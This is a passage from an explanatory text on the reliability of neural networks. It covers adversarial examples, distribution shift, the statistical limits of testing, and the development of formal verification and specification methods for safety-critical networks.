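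Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They admit that the example is somewhat artificial, since few people can edit the pixels in a car's camera. Physical attacks do not need that access. For example, attackers can place patterns called adversarial patches in a scene. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports tests of these patches on object detectors and on small models that process both images and text.

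Those tests included driving images from Waymo that the patches were not designed for. Against one model, InternVL3-2B, the patches worked in 35.4% of cases, down from 57.7%, but the kind of failure also changed. Originally, the model nearly always failed by not reporting the object. On the Waymo images, it mostly reported the object in the wrong place or reported something else, and the rest of a vehicle's software cannot detect such mistakes. Engineers who had designed a safeguard around the failures in their first tests would have guarded against the wrong kind of failure.

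### Do larger models close the gap?

Good test results do carry over to new conditions to a considerable extent. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT was right about twice as often as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, while its lead on ordinary pictures was only about ten percentage points. More varied training data bring more conditions inside the training distribution, so fewer conditions count as shifts.

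It is hard to tell from standard robustness tests what larger models have learned. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that these tests use blur, noise, snow and similar damage, which are common in pictures from the web. A model trained on such pictures may score well because it can cope with unfamiliar damage or because it has seen this damage before. To separate the two explanations, the researchers invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. For example, one rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes.

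One study tested 58 image classifiers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory experiment. Most models did far worse than on the older tests, but the best ones matched or beat the best human participants, whereas people had previously been clearly ahead. This is good evidence that some models generalise to image damage that is new to them.

Other recent experiments still produce large drops in accuracy. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) started from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model added details in up to three rounds (a blurred pond, tiny orbiting planets, a porcelain teacup as a perch), and an image generator drew the result. A separate program checked that the dragonfly was still visible. In each round the team kept the pictures that most misled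 ResNet-50, then tested stronger models on them. Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers. In a similar experiment with questions about images, it fell by about 23% for models that handle both images and text.

Because the procedure selects hard pictures, these figures are not estimates of how often the models would fail in ordinary use. More tellingly, pictures chosen to mislead one old network also misled newer networks with different designs and training.

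Typing errors are a simple example of this problem in text models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical tasks. With the model's "thinking" mode on, the average drop was 14.7 points, the largest among the frontier systems compared. These results come from samples of 100 questions, for which Hoeffding's margin is almost 14 points, so the exact sizes of the drops are unreliable.

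Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied naturally occurring shifts in the requests people sent to OpenAI's models. They grouped the requests by date, type of user and region, then trained smaller models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on one group and tested them on another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of an otherwise identical model trained on requests like those in the test. The models trained on a different group lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were different types of user.

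The experiment shows that a change of users alone, with no attacker or strange pictures, can meaningfully affect performance. However, it did not cover the largest models, and an answer can lose a comparison without being wrong.

### Why more testing does not settle it

Developers should collect test data from every condition they expect, but for equipment whose failure can kill people, the amount of testing required soon becomes impractically large.

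Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 landings without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000.

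A common safety target for aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the developers retrained the network to fix the fault, they would have to start again because the retrained network would be a new one.

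Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly show that ordinary software is reliable enough for life-critical use. Littlewood similarly judged, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, a general safety standard that recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

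So the limit applies to written programs as well as neural networks. But engineers can also review and trace a written program, whereas they must rely almost entirely on the statistics for a network because it is opaque.

How serious this problem is depends on the target failure rate. For a rate of one in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours without a failure are enough, and a hundred test systems could supply them in about four months. Durand and colleagues' proposal to estimate a network's failure probability from samples is therefore reasonable for less critical equipment, as long as the samples resemble the conditions of use. Simulation can supply hours faster, as it did for the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied, but the same-distribution assumption then requires the simulator's mix of situations to match the mix in use.

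Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not solve the problem of testing for very low failure rates, because no feasible experiment can establish that systems fail independently at those rates. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then support the combined figure by testing each system separately in a reasonable time. There are particular grounds for doubting independence in neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples that fooled several networks at once, and the dragonfly pictures that misled one network tended to mislead the rest.

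### Attacks that fail

Testers can search for failures with the methods that produce adversarial examples. A successful attack proves that the network has a fault, because it yields a counterexample. If an attack fails, the network may have no fault of that kind, or the attack may have been too weak. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a network had no such fault when the attack was too weak to find it.

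Defensive distillation was an early case of good test results that did not carry over. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, which made the known attacks much less successful. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that a small modification of an existing attack was enough to defeat it.

Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on disrupting the slopes that attacks follow. One simple way to do this is to round every pixel to one of a few shades before it reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and an attack that looks for the steepest direction cannot find one. But the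 misclassified pictures still exist. For steps like this, the researchers calculated the slope as if the step were a smooth function, and the attack worked again. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly before the conference took place.

The other two defences relied on *adversarial training*, in which developers keep generating adversarial examples and adding them to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of it in 2013. Networks trained this way are usually harder to attack, and the new attacks did not break these two defences. But their developers could not tell from these attacks alone whether a better attack would succeed.

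## How did these problems lead to formal verification?

A proof can settle whether a stronger attack would succeed, but researchers first looked for proofs because of a problem in aviation. Around 2000, well before neural networks became good at recognising photographs, aerospace engineers wanted to use small networks in flight control and fuel gauges but had no accepted way to show that the networks were safe.

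### Neural networks in flight control

NASA and its partners were developing a flight control system that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable, and they tested it on a modified F-15 fighter. The system contained two types of neural network. One estimated how the aircraft responds to its controls, and its weights stayed fixed after training. The other kept learning in flight so that it could compensate for problems such as a jammed rudder.

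NASA's 2002 guide deals mainly with networks whose weights stay fixed. Mackall and colleagues accept traditional "white box" testing, in which testers use their knowledge of the code, for the software that runs a network, but not for the results of training. For those, they recommend comparing outputs with known values and checking points in between for unexpected jumps in the output. A tester can check only some of the infinitely many inputs between any two data points.

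A year later, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, gave both opacity and the limits of testing as reasons why networks did not fit existing certification methods. They wrote that people often consider a network a "black box" whose response may not be predictable, and that one of the few ways to check it is to test it on data similar to the training data. They thought such tests adequate for most systems but not for safety-critical ones. They described several experimental approaches, none of which had become dominant, but did not conclude that engineers needed proofs.

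Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, came closer to asking for proof. They started from the *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. A British defence standard divides such arguments into those based on tests and those based on analysis, and researchers working on networks had supplied mostly test results. Analysis was difficult because typical networks "scatter their functional behaviour around its weights in incomprehensible fashion".

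Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria: a network must perform the intended function, behave predictably and repeatably even while it learns, tolerate faulty inputs, and never produce a hazardous output. No finite set of tests can show by itself that a hazardous output will never occur, so the last criterion in particular calls for analysis. An engineer who worked on aircraft fuel systems had already developed an analytical method for certifying networks, although Kurd and Kelly saw a "complete absence" of such methods.

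### Bounding the output between test points

In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* (US patent 6,473,746, granted in 2002), Zakrzewski argued that networks seemed unpredictable because people confused training with use. Training can have unpredictable results, but once the weights are fixed, the same input always gives the same output. A trained network is then a way to compute a function, like a look-up table, and engineers already knew how to certify look-up tables.

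A table for a fuel gauge might store the quantity of fuel for many positions of the fuel surface in the tank, and the software interpolates for positions in between. An interpolated value never lies outside the range of the stored values around it, so an engineer can find the largest and smallest possible outputs by reading the entries. Nobody can find a network's largest output by reading its weights. Zakrzewski considered this the only real difference between tables and networks for certification, and he set out to remove it.

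He used the certified table as the specification. For every input in a given range, the network's output had to be close enough to the table's. To check this, he needed to know how far the output could stray between the points at which he tested the network. His method relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K that limits how steeply the output can change:

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K × (distance between v and z)

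Suppose a network has one input and K = 5. An engineer runs it at 0 and 0.1 and gets f(0) = 1 and f(0.1) = 1.2. For any x in between, the value at 0 implies that the output is at most 1 + 5x, and the value at 0.1 implies that it is at most 1.2 + 5(0.1 − x), which equals 1.7 − 5x. These two lines cross at x = 0.07, where both equal 1.35, so the output cannot exceed 1.35. By the same reasoning, the output is at least 1 − 5x and at least 0.7 + 5x. Those lines cross at x = 0.03, where both equal 0.85. Every output in the interval therefore lies in [0.85, 1.35].

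If the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.3, this result neither proves nor disproves it. The network might reach 1.35, or the bound might be too high. The engineer can then test another point. If f(0.05) = 1.1, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.175 for the left half and 1.275 for the right half. Both limits are below 1.3, so three runs of the network are enough to prove the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs in the interval.

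An ordinary test score extends to new inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the test items. Zakrzewski's result needs no such assumption, because K is calculated from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, he multiplied the absolute value of each hidden neuron's output weight by the square root of the sum of its squared input weights and by the steepest slope of its activation function, then added up the results. For the hand-made turn limiter, this gives K = 1 + 1 = 2. The output's true steepest slope is only 1, because the second neuron cancels the first. The formula doesn't account for this cancellation, so its bounds are correct but wider than necessary.

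Zakrzewski bounded the difference between a network and a table in a similar way, with some extra calculation to tighten the bounds. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* later describes extending the technique to polynomial networks, a different design. The goal was again to rule out bad outputs across the whole range of inputs without testing each one.

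The guarantee has two important limits. The first is that it holds only within the chosen range of inputs. Zakrzewski dealt with this by moving any input outside the range to a nearby point inside it, as software for look-up tables already did. If the trained turn limiter had this safeguard for the range from −10 to 10, a faulty request of 1,000 would reach the network as 10, and the output would be 3.07 instead of 12.97.

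The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the specification. Zakrzewski considered networks that estimate the amount of fuel in a tank from several noisy sensors, where no table lists the correct answer for each set of readings. He compared these networks with a computer simulation of the tank and its sensors. He warned that if the simulation is wrong, the network will be wrong as well, and the calculated bounds will not reveal the error.

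### Too many points to test

The number of test points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If an engineer divides the range of each input into 20 intervals, a network with n inputs needs 21^n test points. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculated how long testing would take on a computer that can evaluate 20 million points a second.

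| Inputs | Test points | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10^13 | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10^26 | over 400 billion years |

Testing a neural network on every possible 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would be infeasible. Even with only two shades per pixel, there would be about 10^236 possible images to check.

For networks with many inputs, Zakrzewski proposed random sampling instead. If one in a million combinations of input values violates the requirement, testing about 13.8 million random samples reduces the chance of missing every violation to one in a million and takes the computer less than a second. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

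This test cannot provide certainty, because a network can pass it and still fail on one input in ten million. The probability also applies to inputs drawn at random from the permitted range, and real flights may produce the faulty ones much more often. To get certainty for networks with many inputs, researchers needed a method that could rule out failures across whole regions of inputs at once, without testing points throughout them.

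### From robot arms to photographs

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella applied tools from program verification to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They wrote that industry mostly confined networks to uses with the lowest safety requirements because it had no effective way to assure the networks' safety. They considered testing every input untenable, and sampling could give only a probabilistic guarantee.

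Their example was an industrial robot arm. They trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples came from a region they considered safe, within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the network should never predict a position outside it. Its typical error on held-out examples was 0.024 metres, which they called very satisfactory by the usual standards.

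Their verifier nevertheless found joint angles for which the network predicted a position outside the safe region. They widened the limits step by step, and the verifier kept finding counterexamples up to 0.55 metres. The tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres, about 64% larger than the intended one. The largest error in the held-out tests had been 0.123 metres, so those tests gave little indication of how far off the network's predictions could be.

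The verifier replaced the network with a coarser version whose outputs covered everything the real network could produce. If the coarse version stayed within the limits, so did the real one. If the coarse version exceeded them, the violation could be a false alarm, and the verifier tried again with a finer version. Pulina and Tacchella added one false alarm input to the training examples, with the correct answer from a simulator, and trained a new network. They could prove a limit of 0.4 metres for this network, and a second round reduced the limit to 0.355 metres. Adding random inputs helped much less. Retraining sometimes made things worse, so each new network needed its own proof.

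As far as Pulina and Tacchella knew, nobody had investigated formal verification of this kind of machine learning. Zakrzewski had already proved bounds that held for every input in a range, but his work came from aircraft engineering and theirs from computer science. Pulina and Tacchella's method worked only on very small networks. When they made the coarse version 100 times finer, a check that had taken 0.13 seconds took about 27 hours.

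Adversarial examples then gave many more researchers a reason to want proofs. Engineers had long suspected that networks might fail between test points, and adversarial images showed that they did. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) contrasts defences against such examples, which often lacked thorough evaluation, with automated reasoning tools that engineers can apply to a finished network "out of the box". The difficulty with these tools is the amount of computation they need.

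Image classifiers also required a different kind of property. Engineers could compare a fuel-gauge network with a table, but no table lists the correct label for every possible picture. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. Ideally, a classifier would label each picture as a person would, but nobody can write that down as a formula.

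They therefore set a more modest goal. Their tool takes one picture, a small region of similar pictures around it, and a set of permitted changes, such as scratches or a slightly different camera angle. It then checks whether any of these changes alters the network's answer. Because each pixel in a digital image has a finite number of possible shades, the tool can in principle search the region exhaustively. Under certain assumptions about the size of the search steps, it is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. It found slightly altered pictures of cars that one network classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse.

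This kind of check does not require a definition of a car. It assumes only that every picture in the region should have the same label as the original. But the user chooses the region, and a result for one picture does not apply to others.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues cited both problems when they introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLUs. They wrote that developers train networks on a finite set of examples and expect them to generalise, but slight changes to the inputs can cause unexpected errors. They concluded that engineers needed automatic verification, because they cannot find such errors by reasoning about a large network whose structure is "incomprehensible to humans". According to them, earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex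 handled aircraft networks with 300 neurons.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the reasons that these researchers gave form an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers cannot adequately review a trained network by reading its weights.
2. Correct outputs on tested inputs do not establish correct outputs on untested ones.
3. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function.
4. Engineers can state precisely what that function must do.

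The conclusion is that, where a failure would be serious enough, engineers should prove that the function meets the stated requirement.

The argument needs both problems, because opacity supports the premise about review and failure to generalise supports the premise about tests. If engineers could read a network as easily as the three-line turn limiter, they could find the faults that their tests had missed. If test results reliably extended to all other inputs, engineers could use a network safely without understanding it, much as people take medicines that work for reasons nobody fully knows.

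Developers stop changing the weights of most networks before putting them into service. The premise that a network is a fixed function rests on this practice, not on opacity or the failure to generalise. This premise makes a proof possible despite opacity, because a verifier can calculate with the weights directly and does not need a readable account of the network.

The researchers largely assumed that engineers could state the requirement. Zakrzewski could use a certified table, and Pulina and Tacchella could use a range of safe positions. But Pulina and Tacchella also pointed out that networks are useful precisely where nobody knows the function they are supposed to learn. Huang and colleagues could still state a requirement because they asked for much less than correct classification.

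The argument also assumes that someone can carry out the proof in a reasonable time. Zakrzewski's grid satisfies all four premises for a network with 20 inputs, but the calculation would take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Readable rules and runtime monitors

Other researchers accepted that networks were opaque and that tests were not enough, but they did not think that proof was the best response.

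Some researchers hoped to make networks readable through *rule extraction*, which translates a trained network into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this is the output". In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) tried it on the type of network that kept learning in NASA's F-15. A typical rule gave ranges for speed, altitude and two angles, followed by ranges for the network's outputs. Engineers could compare the rules with the requirements documents, and a rule that covered speeds or altitudes outside the aircraft's permitted range would reveal a mistake in how they had set up the network.

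Darrah and colleagues had good reason to prefer rules. They noted that engineers on experimental projects often cannot write precise requirements in advance. Without them, a verifier has nothing to prove, but a person can still read the rules and judge whether they make sense, for example by checking whether the outputs change smoothly from one flight condition to the next.

The extracted rules, however, only approximated the network. They agreed with its classifications 82% of the time on a standard set of iris flower measurements, so an engineer who approved the rules would not have been approving the network's actual behaviour. Darrah and colleagues suggested checking the rules with formal methods, but a proof about the rules would not necessarily hold for the network. More accurate rules might also be so complicated that they were as hard to understand as the weights.

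A decade earlier, Thrun had found a way to extract rules that described a network exactly, which he presented in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. He trained a network with five hidden neurons to predict the position of a robot arm and wanted to know which joint angles would keep the arm from hitting the table. To check a proposed rule, his program assumed that the network gave the opposite answer for some input that met the rule's conditions. It then narrowed the values each neuron could take. If no possible values remained, the assumption was false and the rule was true for every input it covered. One rule classified the arm as safe whenever its second joint was at or below 90.5 degrees and its third at or below 27.3 degrees, which covered 17.1% of all joint positions.

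Thrun wanted rules that people could read, but his program was in effect an early verifier. It also showed how hard it is to describe a network both exactly and briefly. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the possible joint positions, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. The remaining positions lay mostly near the irregular boundary between safe and unsafe. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and he doubted that anyone could accurately translate every network into a short set of rules.

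*Runtime monitors*, another alternative, check a network while it is in use. Kurd and Kelly suggested output monitors to prevent hazardous outputs. They also suggested "guarded" networks, where another part of the system checks for large deviations from the behaviour engineers expect. For the turn limiter, a monitor could be one line of ordinary code that changes any output above 3 to 3 and any output below −3 to −3. Engineers can review that line in a few seconds, and it keeps the aircraft within the limit whatever the network's weights are.

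This is especially attractive for networks that keep learning, because a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once those weights change. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, list tools for checking software during operation among the methods for certifying such systems. A network that takes over after damage to an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn, and what it learns can depend on its starting weights and on sensor noise. Engineers usually cannot guarantee in advance that it will settle on good weights in time.

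A monitor can enforce only what an ordinary program can check while the system is running. The one-line monitor guarantees the limit of 3 degrees per second, but if the pilot requests 2 and the network outputs −2, the monitor accepts the output. To catch this error, the monitor would have to calculate the correct turn rate itself, which would make the network unnecessary. For a network that detects runways, nobody can write a program that calculates the correct answer, so engineers have to find another condition for the monitor to check.

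## What must a network comply with?

A verifier, like a runtime monitor, can check only a condition that somebody has written down. The condition for the turn limiter fits on one line. Nobody knows how to write the condition that matters for a network that detects pedestrians, so engineers prove something weaker or look for a substitute.

### If P, then Q

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the properties that researchers wanted networks to have. Many of these fit a simple form. If N(x) is the network's output for the input x, the property is

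for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(N(x)) holds

P selects the inputs that the property covers, and Q restricts the outputs. For the turn limiter's limit property, P could be "r lies between −1,000 and 1,000" and Q could be "the output lies between −3 and 3". The pass-through property requires N(r) = r, so its Q must include the input as well as the output.

Users normally give a verifier the opposite statement. In the annual verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, each file defines a counterexample, an input for which P holds and Q fails. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. For the trained limiter with a weight of −0.99, the verifier could return the counterexample r = 1,000, for which the output is 12.97.

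The simplest properties are rules that engineers know from the equipment itself. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, contributed three networks to the competition that estimate the *remaining useful life* of a mechanical component from several hundred sensor readings. Some of their properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. With made-up numbers, one might be

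if every vibration reading is above 0.9, then N(x) ≤ 50 hours

*Monotonicity* requires the output to move in a known direction when an input does. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans. If N(x) is the approval score of applicant x, then

for all x and x′: if x′ has a higher income than x and is otherwise identical, then N(x′) ≥ N(x)

This property compares two runs of the network, so a counterexample is always a pair of applicants. Some fairness requirements also compare two runs, such as the requirement that two applicants who differ only in sex must get the same decision.

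The turn limiter must also be monotonic. Its limit and pass-through properties alone allow a turn of −3 for a request of 10. If the output must also never fall as the request rises, N(10) must be at least N(3), which is 3, and the limit rules out anything larger. Together, the three properties determine the output for every possible request.

### Local robustness

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *local robustness*, which means that no change below a set size to one given input alters the network's decision. The user picks an input x₀ with the correct class c and a maximum change ε. If N(x)_j is the network's score for class j, the property is

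for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class j other than c: N(x)_c > N(x)_j

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel. All pixels may change at once, each by up to ε, so the allowed inputs form a box around x₀.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" is 2a − b. For the image a = 0.6, b = 0.5, the difference is 0.7, so the network outputs "cat". Changing each pixel by up to ε can lower the difference by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε. With ε = 0.2, the difference stays at or above 0.1, which proves that the network outputs "cat" for every image in that range. With ε = 0.25, the range includes the image a = 0.35, b = 0.75, for which the difference is −0.05 and the network outputs "dog". In a real network, the scores are not simple weighted sums, and finding the worst case is much harder.

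Some definitions require only that the network's answer stay the same throughout the box, so a network can be proved to meet them even if its answer is wrong for every input in it.

For a network that outputs a quantity, Q can instead require the output to stay close to N(x₀). The robustness properties for the remaining-useful-life networks allow between 2 and 16 of the readings to change, by 5% to 40%.

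A classifier with a continuous range of inputs cannot be strictly robust at every input unless it gives every input the same class. If it gives two different answers, there is a boundary between them, and two nearly identical inputs on either side get different classes. Seshia and colleagues therefore state the global version of robustness in terms of "similar" outputs, which works for scores but leaves the user to decide what counts as similar.

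### Reference functions and stable control

Where engineers already have a trusted function, they can require the network to stay close to it, as Zakrzewski did with his fuel-gauge table. A competition benchmark does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its proposers approximated the network with a set of linear formulas, each for one region of inputs, and asked verifiers to check for each region that

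A·x + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

Here A and b define the linear formula, and L and U set the permitted deviation below and above it. If the property holds, engineers can analyse the formulas instead of the network.

A controller's outputs also affect its later inputs, so a rule about single outputs may not be enough. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre line, and each step moves it to x + N(x). Engineers want to know whether it returns to the line. They can prove this with a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

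for every x in the region other than the target: V(x + N(x)) < V(x)

If N(x) = −0.5x and V(x) = |x|, each step halves the distance, so the property holds. If N(x) = −2.5x, the controller steers in the correct direction but much too hard. A vehicle 1 metre to the right ends up 1.5 metres to the left, then 2.25 metres to the right, and the distance keeps growing.

The competition includes a version of this problem for a simplified drone. Verifiers have to show stability for states in a ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The equations of motion come from a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so a proof covers the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

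### No formula for a pedestrian

In all these examples except local robustness, the inputs are quantities with a known meaning. A camera image is also a list of numbers. But to prove that a network always detects pedestrians, an engineer would need a condition P that holds for exactly those lists that show a pedestrian, in any clothing, posture and light. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception.

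*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs and adds that such a formula would make machine learning unnecessary, because a programmer could turn it directly into a detector. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. People use machine learning because they cannot write the definition down, but then they need the definition to verify the result.

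The requirement for the whole vehicle is much easier to write than one for its camera network. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an automatic braking system, which must keep the distance to every obstacle above a minimum Δ whenever the car is moving. This requirement is precise because distance and speed are physical quantities. But to prove it, engineers need to know which mistakes the camera network can make, which again raises the question of which images show an obstacle. Seshia's group had worked backwards from the vehicle's requirement to the inputs where a mistake would matter most. They describe the result as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

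In practice, researchers fall back on local robustness around labelled pictures, as Huang and colleagues did. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call this "data as specification" and argue that it covers far too little.

They measured distances between pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. For every digit, even the two most similar pictures were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. This is unsurprising, since moving a pen stroke by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1. Proofs for boxes with an ε of 0.05 around every training picture would therefore cover none of the test pictures.

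Larger boxes do not help, because they soon contain pictures that the network misclassifies. Geng and colleagues show a training picture of a 1 and an altered version, with no pixel changed by more than 0.2, that the network classifies as an 8. Any box large enough to reach the nearest test picture would also contain that altered version, so the property would be false.

Boxes also poorly represent the changes that occur in use. Moving a camera slightly changes many pixels in a coordinated way, while a box allows every pixel to change independently. One competition benchmark calculates the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Seshia and colleagues suggest defining similarity by the scene instead, for instance by the positions of cars and pedestrians. That requires a mathematical description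 of how a scene becomes an image, and some researchers now use generative models to provide one.

A local robustness proof is still useful because it rules out every attack of a certain kind on one picture, but a pedestrian detector will almost never process that same picture again.

### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues propose replacing the missing formula with another network. To verify a driving network f, developers train a *specification network* g to recognise stop signs. The property is then

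for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can handle this because g, like f, is a fixed mathematical function. Xie and colleagues suggest that companies could share specification networks, or that regulators and testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV could provide them as references.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks, with hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons, and shrank the traffic-sign pictures to 16 × 16 pixels. One property required the main network to agree whenever a specification network recognised a certain class. All the traffic-sign networks met it, which they think may be because the pictures were so coarse. For handwritten digits, every check that finished found a counterexample. They had not trained the networks to meet these properties.

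A counterexample here shows only that the two networks disagree. Either could be wrong, or the picture could be meaningless noise that g accepts. To get more useful counterexamples, Xie and colleagues used a different kind of specification network, an *autoencoder*, which learns to reproduce its input and usually reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly. They limited a property to inputs that the autoencoder reproduced well, and the counterexamples they show looked much more like digits.

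More seriously, a successful proof does not cover stop signs that g fails to recognise. If g misses a sign half covered in snow, f can drive on without violating the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. This helps, but such networks still often share mistakes. If a regulator supplied the reference network, many people would at least have a reason to look for its mistakes. The network would also need its own evidence of correctness, which for a perception task would again come mostly from tests.

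### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues' 2022 proposal takes the condition P from inside the network. For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on (its output is positive) or off. Pictures of the same digit often turn on many of the same neurons, even when their pixels differ a lot. A *neuron activation pattern* lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and the property becomes

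for every x that follows the pattern for class c: the network answers c

To find the pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues run the network on all the training pictures of a 1. If they set the threshold δ to 0.99, for example, a neuron that is on for at least 99% of the pictures goes on the "on" list, and one that is on for at most 1% goes on the "off" list. The pattern leaves out the rest. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer inputs match the pattern.

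With δ = 0.99, the researchers proved that their network classifies as a 1 every possible input that follows the pattern for 1. Of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, 959 (84%) follow this pattern, while none fall within boxes around training pictures. For the other digits, the patterns matched 71% to 82% of the test pictures. With δ = 1, the patterns matched nearly all the test pictures but were too loose, because for any two digits they could construct an input that followed both patterns.

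On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used patterns only to shrink the boxes around individual pictures. They took seven pictures with known counterexamples and considered only altered versions that followed the strictest pattern. With that restriction, they could prove three of the seven robust even at ε = 0.12, ten times the usual size. The restriction excludes the known counterexamples, so the proofs don't show that an attacker would fail.

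In their 2024 work, they looked for the shortest pattern that still allows a proof, because removing a neuron from the lists can only enlarge the set of inputs covered. In one slice of the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the correct advice was "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and a shortened version covered 32.43%. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but could not verify them with current tools.

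These patterns cover far more than boxes do, but they do not define the digit 1. The proof shows that the network answers "1" if its neurons behave as they usually do for a 1. It doesn't show that the picture looks like a 1 to a person. If a network for skin lesions relied on surgical ink, as in the case D'Amour and colleagues described, the pattern for "cancer" could include the neurons that detect ink, and a verifier could prove the property without exposing the problem.

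Patterns may be more useful as conditions for a runtime monitor, since an ordinary program can easily check whether an input follows a verified pattern. If it does, the network's answer is known in advance, and its neurons are behaving as they did on familiar examples. If not, the system can refer the input to a person or use a simpler method, which would happen with about one in six genuine pictures of the digit 1.

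### Rules learned from data

Another approach is to learn the whole specification from labelled examples. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree, which splits the examples by questions such as "is the second input above 0.3?" until those in each group have similar labels. Each group corresponds to a box in the input space. The resulting property requires the network's output for every input in that box to match the group's most common label or, if the labels are quantities, to lie within one standard deviation of their average.

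Jin and colleagues then tested these rules on new data. When the task was to predict a mobile network's data throughput from four past values, they could compare the rules with ones written by people. Those people had assumed, for example, that steadily rising throughput would keep rising.

| Task | Inputs | Source of rules | Covered examples that obey the rules | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
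| Throughput | 4 | People | 89.6% | 38.9% |
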